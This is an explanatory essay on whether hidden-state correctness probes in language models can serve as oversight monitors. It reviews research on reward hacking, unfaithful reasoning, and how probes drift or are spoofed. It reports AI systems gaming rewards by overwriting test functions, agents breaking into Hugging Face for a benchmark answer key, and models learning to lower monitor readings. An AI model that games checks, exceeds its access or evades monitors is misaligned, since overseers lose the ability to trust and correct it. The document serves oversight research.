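# Can a language model's internal self-verification signals serve as monitors if they can be spoofed?

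## What a latent self-verification signal is and how it can be spoofed

A latent self-verification signal is information inside a language model that predicts whether the answer the model is giving is correct. It is found in the numbers the model computes while producing text, and it can conflict with that text. Researchers read it with small classifiers, and some hope an overseer could use the readings to catch a model that cheats on its task or gives a false account of its reasoning. This works only if the readings stay accurate when something, perhaps the model's own training, tends to distort them.

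A simple example comes from CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the puzzle until its written reasoning followed a fixed pattern. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the trained model tries 40 − 14 − 20 and writes "(not 28)". After three more failed attempts, it tries 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "(this works)".

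Lee and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it wrote "this" or "not", and trained a classifier to estimate from them the probability that the model had found a solution. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time at most layers of the network. Adding its "solved" direction to the activations could make the model declare success on a wrong attempt without correcting the arithmetic.

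### Hidden states, probes and rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen2.5-3B), and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state or activation. The model turns only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, so most of what it computes does not appear directly in the text it writes.

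A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train one, a researcher labels a batch of the model's answers right or wrong, saves the hidden state for each, and adjusts w and b until p fits the labels, leaving the language model unchanged.

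But a probe can use any feature that correlates with its labels. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. In 9 of 11 factual-recall settings, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative.

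The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, like the string of attempts in the puzzle. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The model writes many solutions, a program checks each final answer, and training makes whatever led to the successful ones more likely. The CountDown model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working between the required tags. Neither reward depends on whether the working is sound. This kind of training also doesn't reward honest doubt, because a lucky guess earns as much as a confident correct answer and declining to answer scores the same as an error, as Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*.

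Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing the intended task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a model programming problems, with 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for code that compiled. A loophole let the model overwrite the function that runs the tests, and it learned to do so without being prompted to. Wong and colleagues also mention reward hacking as a possible explanation for a recent incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark.

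A chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect how the model produced its answer. A model might copy its answer from a hint in the question and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. An overseer who reads only the derivation learns nothing about the copying, which is one reason to look at the model's hidden states.

A self-verification signal can help with both problems when it disagrees with the visible result. If the tests pass, or the written reasoning states that the task is solved, while the hidden state indicates that it is unsolved, the mismatch is evidence that something is wrong. The evidence is indirect, since a model could come to treat "passes the tests" as what correct means, which would remove the mismatch. Many hidden-state monitors target hacking directly. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes earlier probes that were trained on examples of hacking and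 caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. Success with a hack probe doesn't automatically carry over to a correctness probe, or the other way round.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean at least three quantities: the confidence the model states in words, the probability it assigns to its output tokens, and the probability a probe computes from its hidden states. People often speak of these as if they were the same.

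A model's stated confidence can differ from a probe's estimate for the same answer. When Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990, it answered York instead of Glasgow and stated a confidence of 85 out of 100. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer gave a probability of 0.665, which was also too high, but less so. Across four sets of factual questions and two models, the probe's probabilities were 5 to 38 times closer to the observed success rates than the models' stated confidence was.

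A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between showing the answer to a user and abstaining. The rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities of the answer tokens did not show this bias toward predicting the choice, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a decision to answer or pass, and the three formats barely agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25.

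In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one direction in a model's hidden states that predicts accuracy and another that predicts stated confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). A model can therefore state more confidence with hardly any movement along the direction that predicts its accuracy.

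It is less clear whether a probe outperforms token probabilities, which are much easier to get. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that in one code-writing model, a probe separated right programs from wrong ones with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.842, against 0.838 for a measure computed from the output probabilities. In another model, the probe scored lower, at 0.677 against 0.703. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that early in the reasoning, hidden states add little across questions once question difficulty is combined with other easily obtained signals, though they can still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Xi and colleagues found that their probe was weak at separating answers to the same question and mostly identified which questions the model could answer.

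### From a score to an alarm

A monitor is any procedure that reads a signal from a model and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold. A monitor that uses a self-verification probe would raise the alarm when the estimated chance of a correct answer fell below the threshold.

Researchers usually grade the score behind a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. A score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers scored at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. A calibrated score can still be bad at separating cases. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern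 in stated confidence. On 842 questions, it had about half the calibration error of agreement among repeated answers, but it also scored half as high on a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

Neither property tells an overseer what an alarm is worth, because that depends on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is a hack, and a monitor catches 95% of hacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are hacks, and 95 of them set off the alarm. So do 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. In general,

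share of alarms that are real = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F),

where r is the rate of bad cases, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. To make half the alarms real in this example, F would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. An overseer might live with nine false alarms in ten if a second look is cheap. If every alarm halts a job, probably not.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls, such as those for mail and files, rather than its hidden states. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

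A second problem is that AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while an alarm uses a single threshold, usually one where false alarms are rare. A score can rank cases well overall and still fail at that threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) built an activation monitor for agents that had read planted instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, yet at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test fell short of the 40 cases Gao had set as a minimum, and on two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible information caught 64% and 72% at the same setting. So monitors don't usually miss every case, but nobody could have predicted this failure from the AUROC. Retries also increase the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, the chance of at least one false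 alarm in ten independent attempts at a task is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

### Four ways the signal can mislead

All of that assumes the signal means what it meant when the researcher trained the probe. It may not, for four different reasons.

A model may calculate 14 × 14 as 197 with no sign of the mistake in its hidden state, in which case a probe can't detect it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected answers that the model had misjudged. Probes trained on correctness often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. It is unclear whether the CountDown probe has the same fault, because its training labels matched the model's own verdict words.

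A probe may also fail because of drift, where further training incidentally changes how the model encodes a property. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) kept training small models, and probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, and a simple linear correction restored the probes. Further training does not always cause this much drift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a base model often still worked on its instruction-tuned version.

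Training can also alter the signal directly. If a developer penalises the model whenever a probe fires, training can lower the penalty either by improving the model's behaviour or by changing its hidden states so that the probe misreads them. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a probe that stayed frozen during such training soon stopped detecting the harmful behaviour, which continued. Training against probes that the researchers kept refitting did change the behaviour, and the probed property stayed readable afterwards. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training.

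Finally, the model itself may shift the signal as it runs, without any change to its weights. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) shows that models can learn to lower the readings of monitors that were not used in their training.

A spoofed signal is a monitored signal that reads "fine" when something is wrong, because something changed the signal without changing the fact it stands for. Strictly, this includes training pressure and the model's own control, which both act on the reading itself, but not sincere error or drift. None of the four triggers the alarm, so an overseer watching it can't tell them apart, but they need largely different remedies. Fresh labels can repair a drifted probe but can't recover information that the hidden state lacks. A held-out monitor, whose verdicts are never used to train or select the model it watches, removes one source of training pressure but doesn't stop a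 model that can already change its own readings.

### Three views

Supporters of using the signal as a monitor argue that hidden states contain information about errors and cheating that is missing from the text, and that a probe can detect it early. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for example, probes could often flag reward hacking while the visible output still looked harmless.

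People who think a self-verification signal can't serve as a monitor point out that the checker is part of the model it checks, so a single fault can corrupt both the answer and the verdict (engineers call this a common-mode failure). They add that once the signal's reading has consequences, training may reward changes to the reading, or the model itself may benefit from changing it.

The conditional view comes from the design of fault-tolerant machines, where engineers trust a self-check only for a stated class of faults under stated conditions. For a probe, those conditions might include testing its threshold at realistic rates of bad cases, recalibrating it after every update, and keeping its verdicts out of training.

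Experiments can address much of the disagreement. If the signal tracks whether the model represents its answer as correct, rather than whether the answer is correct, the first view fails for sincere errors. The signal might still catch a model that cheats and internally represents that it is cheating, but that depends on whether reward hacking and unfaithful reasoning leave a readable trace. The second view requires spoofing to be easy. Experiments can test how far a model can deliberately change its internal signals without special training, and whether training that rewards a good reading improves the behaviour or only the reading. The third view requires the answers to these questions to vary with conditions that an overseer can check.

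## The case for reading a model's own check

A model that tries several approaches to a problem needs some way to tell whether an attempt worked, or it would have no basis for stopping. Supporters of monitoring argue that if the model already computes a verdict on its own work, an overseer can find that verdict in the hidden state and read it, without needing a second system clever enough to check the answer independently. Reading the verdict takes very little compute, and it is available before the model finishes its answer, or when the model writes no reasoning.

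The idea is older than today's reasoning models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Researchers still use a measure from that paper, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Models now write long solutions containing many attempts, so researchers can look for the model's own assessment of each one.

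### Verdicts in the middle of a solution

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such verdicts. A long chain of thought often contains several answers to the same question, because the model reaches one, writes something like "wait" or "alternatively", and tries again. The researchers used these words to split each chain into chunks with one intermediate answer each. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted each answer and compared it with the true one to label the chunk right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small network to predict this label from the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token.

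They did this for six reasoning models. Five had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and learned to reason by imitating solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder mathematics exam) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). For each of the 24 pairs of model and dataset, the researchers picked the smallest of the ten best probes. In 15 cases it was a plain linear probe, so extracting the information takes little computation.

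For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The paper's text gives every score as above 0.7, but the KnowLogic score is lower. Probes on larger models generally scored higher, and the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, although that test covered only 104 answers to 25 problems.

The probes were also fairly well calibrated. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between the probe's probabilities and the observed success rates.

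| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as below 0.1. Most are, but the error reaches 0.14 for the smallest model on AIME.

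A probe with high accuracy can still accept too many wrong answers. On AIME, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B classified 85% of answers correctly, but only 37% of the answers it accepted were right. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B classified 83% correctly but scored only 0.49 on macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each. A classifier that accepted every answer would score about 0.45.

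A monitor will also encounter tasks it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a probe on one dataset and applying it to another. The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are below, with AUROC first and calibration error in brackets.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
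| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred well between school problems and competition problems. But a probe trained on school arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, not far above guessing. This is partly because the signal on logic puzzles was weak, since even the probe trained on them got only 0.67. The logic-puzzle probe ranked AIME answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average, so an overseer who kept the old alarm threshold would get a very different rate of alarms from the one intended.

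Zhang and colleagues also read hidden states from earlier paragraphs in a chunk, before the model had stated its answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower shortly before the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret alone, because about 77% of this model's training chunks contained a right answer, so a classifier that accepted everything would do about as well. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of right answers, also rose as the model neared its answer, so the hidden states do give some early warning.

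The model didn't use all of this information, which is perhaps the best result for supporters. Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning on MATH once the probe's probability for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, and kept that answer. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at roughly the same number of tokens.

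Without intervention, the model kept rechecking answers that the probe already rated as very likely right. This matters for oversight because the hidden state contained information that the model's behaviour did not fully reflect. But a probe used to decide when to stop can tolerate some errors, since most of the answers are right anyway and a mistake results in one wrong answer. Monitoring for cheating is harder because it requires finding rare failures among many normal outputs.

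### What a reading costs and what it adds

A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so running it takes little extra compute. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) had each model write eight solutions to each problem and used a verifier to choose one. Their verifier, a network with about 2 million parameters, read the hidden states at the ends of the reasoning steps. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it matched or beat a verifier with 55 million parameters that read the text.

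The small verifier also needed roughly 100,000 times less computation per solution than a 7-billion-parameter text verifier. It performed nearly as well on school problems, but the larger verifier did better on harder mathematics, especially AIME. The small verifier needed little training data. With 25 labelled problems and 64 sampled solutions to each, it brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 83.4% on GSM8K, and with 500 problems to 86.2%.

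Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, did without a trained verifier altogether. For each solution, they subtracted the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the hidden state at the end, layer by layer. They averaged these differences over 10,000 correct solutions to get one reference point, and over 10,000 incorrect solutions to get another. Their method accepts a new solution if it lies closer to the "correct" average than to the "incorrect" one. The distance to an average is

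d = (1/L) Σ ‖Δₗ − Vₗ‖,

where L is the number of layers, Δₗ is the new solution's difference at layer l and Vₗ is the average difference at that layer.

On AIME 2024, this rule correctly classified 80.9% of the solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, judging the same solutions, was correct on 58.6% without their reasoning and 47.5% with it. The rule also helped to choose among answers. A majority vote over 64 solutions got 17 of the exam's 30 problems right (56.7%), while a vote over the 16 solutions closest to the "correct" average got 21 right (70.0%).

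The gains were smaller elsewhere. For a stronger model, Polaris-4B, the rule was about as accurate as GPT-4o on AIME 2024 (81.1% against 80.1%) but rejected only 51% of the wrong solutions. On a collection of questions from physics, law, finance and other fields, the rule was right about 60% of the time, even though Liang and colleagues had computed new averages from the same collection.

*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is more cautious. It describes "measurable geometric differences" between correct and incorrect solutions, where the earlier version called the two separable, and it limits the method to tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure. This limit matters for oversight because building the probe requires solutions already labeled right or wrong. If the labels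 come from a test suite that the model has learned to cheat, the probe will learn to rate cheating as success.

Labels can also cost more than the probe. *ReProbe* (2025) describes a small step-by-step verifier that is competitive with far larger text verifiers and needs no human labels, but having DeepSeek-R1 annotate 32,000 solutions for it cost more than $2,000. The verifier works only on the model whose hidden states it was trained on, whereas a text verifier can judge any model's output. Combining the two kinds gave better results than either alone, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

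In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hidden-state probe adds to what an overseer can get from the text. For comparison, they trained a classifier on eleven simple features of the written reasoning, such as its length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The probe did better, reaching 0.81 for both, but the improvement was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as their standard.

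Subhnil and colleagues then looked at which errors the probe missed. They restarted each wrong solution from many points and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. In some cases, the model couldn't reach the right answer even from the beginning. In others, it could until one step ruined the solution, and in the rest, it could throughout.

At an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe for the larger model missed 47% of the errors where the right answer was still reachable, 81% of the solutions that one step had ruined, and nearly the same share of those where the problem was out of the model's reach. So the probe was least likely to flag the errors that the model was least able to fix. A stricter threshold would catch more of these failures but also flag more correct solutions.

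The hidden states still contained the information despite the missing warning. A second probe, with a different training design, read the same states and reversed the order, scoring solutions ruined by one step below the recoverable ones. Finding the step where a solution went wrong was harder. No single probe tested did this better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone.

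### Whether the signal comes from training

Knowing where the signal comes from would help an overseer judge whether the next model will have it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on long chains of thought strengthens it. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same family that writes short solutions. On MATH, the probe for the short-solution model did much worse, even when both probes predicted only whether final answers were correct. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the short-solution model produced one answer per problem. Its probe therefore had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with more than 6,000 chunks for the reasoning model's probe.

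Reasoning itself may matter as much as the training. Li and Zhu tested Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a long "thinking" phase. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered MATH problems, their verifier ranked answers to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.657 without thinking and 0.884 with it. The model's weights are identical in the two modes, so training can't explain the difference.

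This result held only when the verifier read just the final answer that followed the thinking. When it also read the thinking, the AUROC was only 0.672. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of a solution often reflect a hypothesis that the model will later drop. An early reading can therefore be accurate about the current attempt but misleading about the final answer.

Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as another source of the signal. They argue that it gives a model feedback on bad solutions as well as good ones, which separates the two in its hidden states, while imitation shows the model only good solutions. In their tests, models trained by imitation gained little from reranking their own solutions, and models trained by reinforcement learning could improve the choice among other models' solutions. But the evidence is weak. One of those improvements, from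 76.7% to 80.0%, is one extra problem out of 30, and five of the six models in which Zhang and colleagues found a usable signal had learned by imitation.

### A check traced through the network

A signal is easier to trust if someone can show how the model computes it. In the CountDown puzzle, the model has to compare its latest result with the target number in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues used this comparison to trace the check through their 3-billion-parameter model.

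They began with the model's 576 attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had just found a correct solution, 33 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number. All but one were in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers.

Some units in the second half of the network each add a fixed vector to the hidden state when active. Some of these vectors nearly align with the probe's "solved" direction, and they make words such as "success", "correctly" and "yes" more likely. Vectors close to the "unsolved" direction do the same for words such as "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

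To test whether the model depends on these parts, Lee and colleagues switched them off in 300 puzzles that the model had solved and recognised as solved. Without the 33 heads, the model almost always marked its correct solution as wrong and kept trying combinations. Removing just three heads, all in layer 17, had the same effect and sharply reduced the activity of most of the later "success" units, which links the heads to those units.

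Switching off only the "success" units made the model less certain, but it usually still wrote "this works". Switching off the "failure" units as well worked better because it removed a push toward "success". In this network, an inactive unit still outputs a small negative value, and a negative amount of "failure" moves the hidden state toward "success".

Switching off other selections of heads, including one of eight, also disabled the check, so the three heads are not the whole mechanism. Reinforcement learning did not create the mechanism from nothing, either. Lee and colleagues gave five worked examples in the prompt to the original model, which had not had this training. Switching off the heads that attend to the target disabled its check too, though switching off only the three heads was less effective there. Training seems to have concentrated an existing mechanism in a few heads.

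Lee and colleagues got only a partial result in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, and even then the model usually recovered. It would first label a correct solution as wrong and then write something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." They take this as a hint of a larger circuit with more routes from the target number to the verdict. The model can also recheck what it has written, so its verdict at one moment isn't necessarily final. This redundancy makes a fault in a few heads less likely to disable the check, but it also means that a probe at one position captures less of the check.

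CountDown is also an unusually easy case for a self-check, because the prompt contains the target number and the model only needs to find it and test whether its own result matches. Most questions don't come with a target. To check the claim that Glasgow was a City of Culture in 1990, a model has to rely on the same stored knowledge that produced the claim, so if that knowledge is wrong, the check may be wrong too. Lee and colleagues speculate that a similar "solved" region of the hidden state exists for such questions, but they didn't look for it.

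Lee and colleagues also used the probe's direction to change the model's verdict. In one puzzle, the model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It calculated 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 and correctly marked that as a failure. When they added the "solved" direction to layers 24 to 36, the model made the same calculation, wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" and submitted it. In another puzzle, the steered model endorsed a wrong result and then went back to searching. These are a few examples, not a systematic test, but this kind of steering would also affect a monitor. For a linear probe with weights w, adding a·w to the hidden state h (with a above zero) raises w·h by a‖w‖², which raises the probe's estimate.

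### Checking an answer from memory

Factual questions are a harder test because the model has no target to look up and, if it answers directly, no working to check. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it could catch its own errors here. If it always writes the most probable answer and its confidence is that probability, it can never rate another answer higher. To detect an error, it needs a second signal that is at least partly independent of the one that produced the answer.

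Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a candidate signal. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded its hidden state at the line break right after an answer. At that position, the model can draw on the question and the answer but not on anything later, such as a request to rate its confidence. The hidden state already contained information about the confidence the model would state, and much of this information was missing from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. So the model evaluates its answer without being asked, and an overseer could read the evaluation before the model writes anything about it.

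A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), tested whether this signal helps the model find mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing any reasoning and got 75.5% right. The researchers showed it each answer again, asked whether it was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Its accuracy was then 79.2%.

A linear probe on the line break predicted the model's yes-or-no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, before the model had reached the instruction to verify. The best combination of outward signs, including stated confidence and token probabilities, reached 0.908. The gap was much wider on wrong answers alone, where the probe scored 0.958 and the outward signs 0.715. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.564, so the probe wasn't relying on simple features of the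 text.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, which was often wrong. (Whether correctness probes in general track the truth or the model's opinion is a separate dispute.) Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. If each rejection raised an alarm, the alarms would catch 32% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of right answers. Because about a quarter of the answers were wrong, roughly 84% of the alarms would be real. Such an alarm would be very useful to an overseer, as long as nobody took the absence of an alarm as proof that an answer was right.

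Gemma was also worse at judging its own answers than at judging ones GPT-4o had made up. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones using d′, a score where 0 means no ability. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o, and 5.08 on absurd ones.

The probe also gave some information about which errors the model could fix. In the 856 cases where the model changed a wrong first answer, the probe weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614. The outward signs did no better than chance, at 0.475. The same test of the probe on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave 0.774.

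Kumaran and colleagues tested whether such a probe merely recognises hard questions. They estimated P(IK) for each question by sampling 20 answers and counting how many were right. The probe still added information after they controlled for this estimate. The direction that predicted the verdict was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted P(IK), with a cosine of 0.007.

They also checked that the model uses the signal. When they replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a test set of 1,000 questions. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Disrupting the line break alone did not impair it, because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

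Restoring some later positions, however, did not help the model, even though a probe could predict the verdict from them. A probe that works well may therefore be reading a copy of the verdict that plays no part in the model's decision, and anyone building a monitor would have to run experiments like these to find out.

Like the CountDown verdict, the stored evaluation can be changed from outside. Kumaran and colleagues raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence by adding a direction to its hidden state at the line break. Swapping in the hidden state from a different question had a similar effect. A low-confidence state made the model less confident in an answer it would otherwise have rated highly, although the question and answer stayed the same. Training can also move a signal. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report that a CountDown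 model's performance collapsed when they put an almost perfect correctness probe into its reward.

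## The case against: checker and system fail together

A second check is worth having if it catches mistakes that the first one let through. People who doubt that a self-verification signal can serve as a monitor expect it to miss most of them, and part of their argument doesn't depend on training pressure or on a model that hides anything. It goes roughly like this:

1. One set of weights, trained on one body of data, produces both the answer and the hidden state that a probe reads.
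2. A gap in the data or a flaw in the weights can therefore corrupt the answer and the signal together.
3. The signal will then tend to read "correct" on the same questions that the model gets wrong.
4. A check that fails on the same questions as the answer removes few errors, even if it looks accurate on average.

The answer and the signal fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Look Before You Leap* about methods in which a language model evaluates and revises its own output. They argue that because the model checks its output in the same representation space it writes in, it is "structurally ill-equipped to escape incorrect convictions".

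Ryu and colleagues accept that a model is badly placed to check itself, but they think some parts of it are better placed than others. They built an internal signal that measures how much the probability of each next token depends on a particular block of layers. Unusually high values were more common on false tokens, so they trained a probe to predict the signal and steered the model away from those tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, one factuality score rose from 47 to 67, but the share of exactly matching answers on another benchmark fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. In two other models, most of the changes were small.

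Gemma's trouble spotting its own wrong trivia answers fits the argument fairly well, since the same gaps in knowledge could cause an error and hide it. But the model did catch some of its errors, so the strength of the argument depends on how closely errors correlate with failures to detect them. Software engineers have been arguing about this kind of correlation since the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

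Spare parts protect a machine against wear, since two pumps rarely wear out at the same time, but not against a design mistake, which every copy shares. Software faults are design mistakes, so engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

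Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

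The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Given the individual failure rates, independence implies that two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. The test statistic was

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of joint failures, n the number of inputs and P the probability of a joint failure under independence. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and z was 100.5.

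Copying between classmates can't explain this, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. Parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, handled the case where the angle at one point is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The programmers gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

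Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no strict development process, and that the testing was too light. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found very few identical faults.

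Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, so poor quality was an unlikely explanation for the coincident failures. The six-language experiment had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed together, which can happen without identical faults. Many of the faults that made Knight and Leveson's programs fail together looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. They also pointed out that a team including one of the critics, John Kelly, had rejected independence in a NASA experiment with 20 programs.

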